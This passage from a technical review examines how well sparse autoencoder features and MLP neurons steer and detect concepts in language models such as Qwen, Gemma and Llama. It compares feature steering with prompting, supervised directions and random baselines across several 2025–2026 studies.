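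Khan and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which found only 57.5% of the refusals that a separate judge identified. They argue that the true minimum strengths are therefore probably lower and the true correlations stronger. That would follow if the search missed refusals at random, but its agreement with the judge was 78% overall and only 50% at a strength of 20, where many replies were repetitive. They also didn't steer with random directions for comparison, so the results don't show how much of a ten-point rise is specific to these features. Nor does a minimum strength show whether a feature acts as a switch or a dial, since either would produce a ten-point rise at some strength.

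### A label that fits only some strengths

A feature can also produce something other than what its label describes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They steered it on eight questions about the model's nature, such as whether it is sentient, with 12 replies per question at each strength:

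| | −1,000 | −500 | No steering | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Replies flagged as degenerate | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word variety, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Replies without heavy repetition | 29% | 90% | 93% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers less common. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher and said it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1,000, it made no disclaimers and repeated its contemplative phrases in loops.

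The second row uses a common kind of automatic check, which flags very short replies, a word repeated six times in a row, and long runs of one character. It found no problems at +500. But a reply can repeat whole phrases and still pass, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also divided the number of different words in each reply by the total number of words. At +500, this ratio was less than half its usual value, and only 12 of 96 replies avoided heavy repetition. The contemplative voice does appear, but most of the replies that use it are poor text.

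They also tried measuring how improbable the steered text was under the unsteered model. This favoured the wrong replies, because repetitive text is easier to predict than a coherent change of style. They chose the threshold for heavy repetition by looking at examples and haven't checked it against human ratings.

A feature of Gemma 2 2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result, though at a negative strength. At −200, the share of replies written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Word variety stayed at 98% of normal. At least 61% of the replies must have contained both the collective "we" and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the change as one form of speech replacing another. At −400, disclaimers almost vanished, but the text became highly repetitive.

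The feature's label may partly explain why the Qwen result is surprising. When language models relabelled the feature from the replies that activated it most strongly, they described it as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, growth and purpose, and didn't mention disclaimers. Given that description, a contemplative voice at +500 is roughly what one would expect.

Nobody knows how many features change modes in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished philosophical replies from the rest, using a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered text was just words separated by commas. But it only flags features whose typical vocabulary disappears, so it missed the disclaimer feature, whose typical vocabulary became more common. The strengths that change Qwen's style also make its text repetitive, so a clean change of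 mode would be hard to find in that model.

### Suppressing several features at once

Features with related labels may be able to stand in for one another. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder about the cosmos. Subtracting 500 times any one direction left the recipes and tyre instructions intact, but subtracting 500 times all three produced text with the form of an answer and little content. For example, the soup recipe had a heading and a difficulty level but meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of details, and the engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure".

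They conclude that the model needs at least some of these features to fill in the content of an answer. To test whether removing any three features would do the same, they tried five other sets of three, chosen to be active on practical prompts and to produce a change of about the same size. The meaningless codes were specific to the original set, appearing in 7 of its 72 replies and in none of the 360 replies from the other sets. But all five other sets damaged the text in different ways, and the automatic check flagged 8 to 54% of their replies, compared with 4% for the original set.

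Another possibility is that three subtractions have more effect because they make a larger change than one. The three directions are almost at right angles, and their sum has a length of 1.91, so the combined edit has a length of about 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with subtracting 1,000 times the philosophy direction alone, and with subtracting 1,000 times each of 50 random directions. All three kinds of edit make the activation vector 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as the original, with a cosine of 0.64 to it. If only the size of the change mattered, they should all have similar effects. The table includes the same comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, using that model's own features.

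| | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: replies with meaningless codes | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Qwen: replies flagged as degenerate | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen: relative word variety | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama, practical prompts: replies flagged as degenerate | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, practical prompts: relative word variety | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

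On Llama, subtracting feature directions did far more damage than subtracting random ones, but subtracting three features did about as much as subtracting one. On Qwen, subtracting random directions reduced word variety as much as subtracting the single feature did and triggered the automatic check more often, but it rarely produced the codes. The evidence that direction matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that the three features play a special role together.

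In Gemma 2 2B, adding three features, each with a coefficient of 200, made 58.3% of the practical replies degenerate. One feature at the same coefficient made none degenerate, and random directions matched in size made 1.7% degenerate. Much of the gap between one feature and three probably comes from the size of the change, since the three together make a change of length 345, and one feature alone made 38.9% of the replies degenerate at a coefficient of 400.

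These experiments also don't show what happens when the features are off, because each edit subtracts about a third of a typical activation vector's length along each feature, however active the feature was. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected the features for being more active on introspective replies than on practical ones, so on a recipe the edit probably pushes all three far below zero. Setting all three to zero at once on the same prompts would show whether the model can write a recipe without them.

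### Steering with groups of split features

If an SAE has split a concept into several features, steering with only one of them may miss part of the concept. Many methods therefore steer with many features at once, often the $k$ whose activations differ most between examples with and without the desired behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, varied $k$ from 100 to 1,500 and found that performance usually rose at first as $k$ increased, then levelled off or fell. Some sets with half their features chosen at random from lower in the ranking did better than the standard top 100.

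Their own method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds each one's nearest neighbours by decoder similarity, giving less weight to less similar neighbours. On a test of avoiding toxic text with Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 62.8% without steering. Most gains on other tasks and models were smaller, often one or two percentage points, and fluency hardly changed.

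Adding neighbours worked better than adding random features from the same pool or selecting ten times as many features. This supports the idea that related features carry useful parts of the same behaviour. But Liu and colleagues' examples don't clearly show that the neighbours are pieces of a split concept. One feature for differing values in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. A feature for anger had a much more relevant neighbour, for profanity and strong negative emotions, but their cosine similarity was only 0.20.

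Steering with more features doesn't always help much. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, eight features from four layers worked only slightly better than one. All eight were active on text about the tower, so they may have supplied much the same information.

### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt gives the most extreme examples of effects that depend on a vector's strength or on the other vectors added with it. One experiment trained a single vector $v$ to steer a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on whether $\alpha_1 v$, $\alpha_2 v$, $\alpha_3 v$ or $\alpha_4 v$ is added. In another, the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ each steer towards their own task, but adding both steers towards an unrelated third task.

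The first result contradicts the "intensity as scaling" part of Olah's definition of a linear representation, and the second contradicts the part about adding vectors. Hewitt concludes that models process directions in highly nonlinear ways and that researchers should test each intervention instead of assuming linearity.

Similar patterns can arise even when effects on the logits add up exactly. Suppose three answers start with equal logits, $v_1$ adds 3, 0 and 2, and $v_2$ adds 0, 3 and 2. The first answer is the most likely with $v_1$ alone, and the second with $v_2$ alone. With both vectors, the totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the third answer is the most likely. Increasing the strength of one vector can also make several answers the most likely in turn. Hewitt's tasks concern whole replies, so the cause may be more complicated, but the outcomes alone don't prove that the model represents concepts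 nonlinearly.

One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors for this purpose, so they may not correspond to anything the model normally represents. SAE features come from the model's own activations, and their training doesn't reward having several effects. Hewitt replies that there is no clear reason to call SAE features more natural, and that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. The objection needs a precise definition of "natural" that excludes these vectors. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

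The reply is a fair challenge to the general theory, but a vector that steers well isn't necessarily a good model for SAE features. People who use an SAE need to know how often its features change their effect with strength, and they can't learn that from an optimised example. They could learn it by steering a random sample of features at many strengths, if the model's text stayed coherent over enough of the range.

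## Do these features control a model better than other directions or neurons?

Successful steering shows that a feature overlaps with something the model uses, but not that the feature is one of the model's own units. If someone turns up a feature labelled "dinosaur" and the model starts writing about dinosaurs, the label has predicted the effect, but other vectors might have done the same. Suppose the model represents dinosaurs along a direction $u$ of length one. Adding $\alpha v$, where $v$ also has length one, moves the activation vector by $\alpha\cos(u, v)$ along $u$. If the cosine is 0.5, $v$ needs only twice the strength of $u$ to move the activation equally far along $u$, although it also moves the activation 1.73 units perpendicular to $u$ for each unit along $u$.

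If random directions steer a model as well as a feature does, the feature's effect isn't specific to the direction the SAE learned. If a direction computed from a few labelled examples steers better, the SAE hasn't found the best way to control the concept. A feature that loses either comparison may still be meaningful, because something can control a model well without being a unit of the model. For example, a prompt asking for text about dinosaurs works very well, and a prompt isn't a unit of the model.

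### Prompts and simple directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of supervised direction. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. They trained the supervised methods on texts with and without each concept, written by a language model.

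In the detection task, each method scores new texts for the presence of a concept. The result is the AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it (0.5 is guessing). In the steering task, the model follows ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A judge model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($F$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for including the concept ($C$), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

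$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C}$$

A reply with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any of the three marks is zero, the score is zero, even for a reply that mentions dinosaurs throughout but ignores the question.

These are averages over the four combinations of model and layer:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
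| ReFT-r1 (one direction per concept, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of a single vector, and it scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. So a single direction added in the same place can steer better than the SAE's directions did. The difference between average activations, which requires no training, also did somewhat better than the SAE features.

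The feature whose label matched a concept was a mediocre detector of that concept, but the SAE usually contained another feature that was nearly as good as a supervised probe. Switching to that feature did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features, so a direction can detect a concept very well and still be poor at steering the model toward it.

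Wu and colleagues steered by adding a feature's decoder direction. When they tried clamping instead, small clamped values had much the same effect as large ones. This is odd, because on a token where the feature was off, ten times the clamped value should make ten times the change. The result is probably better treated as an unexplained quirk of the set-up than as evidence for two-state features. A switch would be insensitive to strength, but it would also need to produce the labelled concept reliably, and clamping did worse than adding.

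### A reply with different labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. (Choosing features by output score had already raised the scores considerably.) They started from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched those tags to features of Gemma 2 9B as follows:

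1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold.
2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score that adjusts for how common the tag is.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that barely promote their own tokens.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

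With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ as the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, the adjusted score is

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is a constant that they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses. The method therefore selects for specificity more than for sensitivity.

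They also used SAEs with 131,000 features and an L0 of only 10 or 11, clamped each feature at every token, and chose its strength from 20 values between 100 and 575. Wu and colleagues had chosen a strength for each concept in the original benchmark, not one for all features as the later paper says, so the choice of strength probably explains less of the improvement than it seems to.

On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. This is a large improvement, because Wu and colleagues had reported scores of about 0.6 for LoRA on this model and less than 0.2 for SAE features. Prompting still worked better than the features.

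The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's earlier score, which was measured on different concepts. They reran prompting on the new concepts, and its score also rose, possibly because one-word tags are easier to follow than the often convoluted labels in the public catalogue. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

The original benchmark also measures how well an SAE can steer towards a given concept, while the reply measures how well the best-matched features from a whole dictionary steer. The reply's measure leaves out every concept for which the SAE has no good feature. It is relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether any features behave as labelled, but less so to someone who needs to control a particular behaviour.

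Still, some of the findings support the labels. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference, so features chosen almost entirely by what activates them had the matching effect. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old public labels, which suggests that the method found better features as well as better labels. A low L0 didn't matter much. But Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the LlamaScope SAEs, so the improvement may be specific to Gemma.

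### What steering costs compared with prompting

With the new labels, feature steering scored nearly as high as prompting for introducing the concept. Its overall score was still lower, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following.

Examples from the same experiments show this loss. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept and zero overall. With a "Formula 1" feature turned up, the model invented lyrics about pole position when asked for a verse by Rick Astley. An alcohol feature did much less damage. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly, then added a reminder to drink responsibly.

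With a prompt, the model can apply a concept only where it fits, whereas clamping a feature adds the same direction to every token, including those of the question. The model in the Montgomery example may have lost track of the question because the edit changed how it was represented. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it less suitable for products than for research, where it can test whether a label describes a real effect.

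They also note that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train chat models to follow written instructions but not to respond sensibly to a clamped feature. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a scientific tool, but it doesn't help someone choosing how to control a model.

The judge model adds some noise to all of these scores. With an "ornithology" feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird that grew up among finches, and the judge gave it zero for including the concept. With a "Spain" feature, the model wrote code comments in Spanish, which also got zero. Such errors would lower the scores of features with indirect but recognisable effects. In a small trial, students tended to give higher scores than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

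### SAEs with random parts

The comparisons so far ask whether something else controls a model better than a trained SAE. A different check is to damage the SAE itself and see whether its scores fall. The work on crowded artificial concepts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes such a test on real language models, with three kinds of partly random SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns as usual.
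- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features are active are random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual tests measure how well an SAE has learned the model's concepts, these versions should do much worse. For BatchTopK SAEs with about 74 thousand features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were as follows:

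| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The middle column measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as a sentiment, a language or a news topic. Guessing would score 0.5. The frozen decoder came within three percentage points of the trained SAE. In a test of labels, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Many features of the partly random SAEs had sensible themes, such as words for kindness or expressions about future deadlines.

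Dictionary size explains part of this. If someone uses labelled examples to pick the best of 74 thousand features, they will find one that correlates with almost any broad topic, even if none of them represents that topic specifically. A good score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence about the typical feature.

But all of these SAEs are partly trained. The SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which determines when each feature is active, so it is not very surprising that its features detect recognisable themes. The SAE with a frozen encoder cannot learn what its features detect, and its labels were much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

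The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length one at right angles to $r$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so training can choose a $u$ that points nearly straight at it. The feature then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept. That is roughly the similarity between the "starts with S" feature in Gemma Scope and the matching probe, and that feature came from ordinary training.

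*Sanity Checks* correctly calculates that the chance of one of the random directions starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. The SAE therefore can't match the concept that closely, but a weaker match remains possible. The other 64% of the squared length may do little harm if later layers mostly ignore random directions.

A tighter limit is therefore more informative. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part of each direction has a length of at most 0.31. The variance explained dropped to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the single-feature accuracy to 0.637, so even a small learned part is enough for most of the score.

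Trained SAEs were also significantly better than partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing, across three layers of two models with three training runs for each kind of SAE. The close scores in the paper's summary (0.69 against 0.72, and 0.73 against 0.72) use whichever random version did best on each test, which was a different version each time. The experiment shows that an SAE can score well on these benchmarks without having a correct set of features, but it doesn't settle whether a trained SAE's features are correct.

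After 5% of training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, even though most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. At least early in training, then, an SAE reconstructs well by slightly adjusting the random directions it started with, which may help explain why features differ between seeds.

### Changing one fact about a city

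The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one property of something without changing the others. For example, an intervention might try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answers about the city's continent and language. This is close to the fourth requirement for a switch, because a clean switch for "country" should change only the country.

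The test encodes the activation at "Paris" with an SAE and replaces the values of some features with their values at "Tokyo". A mask trained on labelled examples, with one on/off entry per feature, determines which values to replace. The model then continues from the edited activation. The final score averages how often the targeted property changes as intended and how often the other properties stay the same.

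An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on this average, because it fails completely on the first number and succeeds completely on the second. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, the soft-frozen decoder 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The frozen decoder's total score of 0.554 is about three quarters of the trained SAE's, but its improvement over doing nothing is only about a quarter as large.

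At layer 19 of the same model, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.512 and the random versions scored between 0.491 and 0.509, probably because no version could make the edit there. The layer 12 result is the most troubling for anyone who uses RAVEL to judge SAEs, because the gap between the trained SAE and the soft-frozen one was within the variation between training runs.

The mask also makes the test a poor measure of single features. With 74 thousand directions in 2,304 dimensions, a suitable subset can approximate almost any edit, even if each direction in it is meaningless alone. A high score shows that the dictionary contains a useful combination, but not that it contains a "country" feature someone could find by its label and turn on.

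### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers developed SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be interpretable. Several researchers argued in November 2026 that this was wrong. If they are right, people can study and edit neurons, which are already part of the model.

The neurons in question sit in a transformer's MLP layers. Each one adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a layer's output has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction:

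$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its output vector. Turning a neuron up or down is the same kind of edit as turning a feature up or down, but there is no reconstruction error, and the neurons don't depend on an SAE's dictionary size or random seed. Unlike SAE features, neurons in current models can have negative activations, which subtract their output vector. A neuron's role can differ depending on whether its activation is positive or negative.

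In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. Neurons had few distinct roles, and most had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the weaker result because random text is easy to reject, as it is when testing labels for SAE features. A more demanding test was to ablate a neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could undo.

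These descriptions cover amounts as well as presence, and they work best when the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on a neuron the more strongly it fires, and that some neurons have several unrelated roles. So the evidence supports treating neurons as units, but not the idea that they are simply on or off.

### Detecting and steering with neurons

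The most direct evidence about control comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models using the text that activates them, automated descriptions, and readouts of what their output vectors contribute. Neither used labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

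If vectors already in the model steer about as well as those from trained tools, steering success gives little reason to prefer a learned dictionary such as an SAE. But the selection used each neuron's contribution to the output as well as its inputs. SAE features also steer better when people choose them by their outputs, so a fair comparison would select neurons and features in the same way.

A neuron's role can be clearer from its effect on the output than from the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both when the model completes a fact about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which is based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. Its inputs look like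 a mixture of computer security and scripture, but it has the same clear effect on the output in both contexts.

In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

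### Does this remove the need for superposition?

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also from Goodfire, makes the boldest version of the argument. It proposes, as a working hypothesis, that much of the original evidence for superposition was misread. In a well-known early example, a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says that no later neuron reads the combination back out.

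InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the architecture without changing the network's size or training data, and found that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that networks start mixing unrelated concepts when they run out of capacity.

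For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Better tools and different models could both have contributed to the difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

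A unit can respond to several things that are related in an understandable way and still be a poor switch for any one of them. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but someone who turned the neuron up to get advice on home repairs might also get an unwanted effect on spelling.

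The residual stream would still have superposition even if nearly every neuron had a single function. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, about 459,000 in all, and they write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. If most of those neurons have distinct functions, the stream must carry many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is the superposition hypothesis. Single-function neurons therefore weaken the case for training SAEs on neuron activations more than the case for training them on the residual stream.

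Individual facts are also hard to turn off by changing neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model answered a factual question incorrectly. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person can use them to see how the model recalls it.
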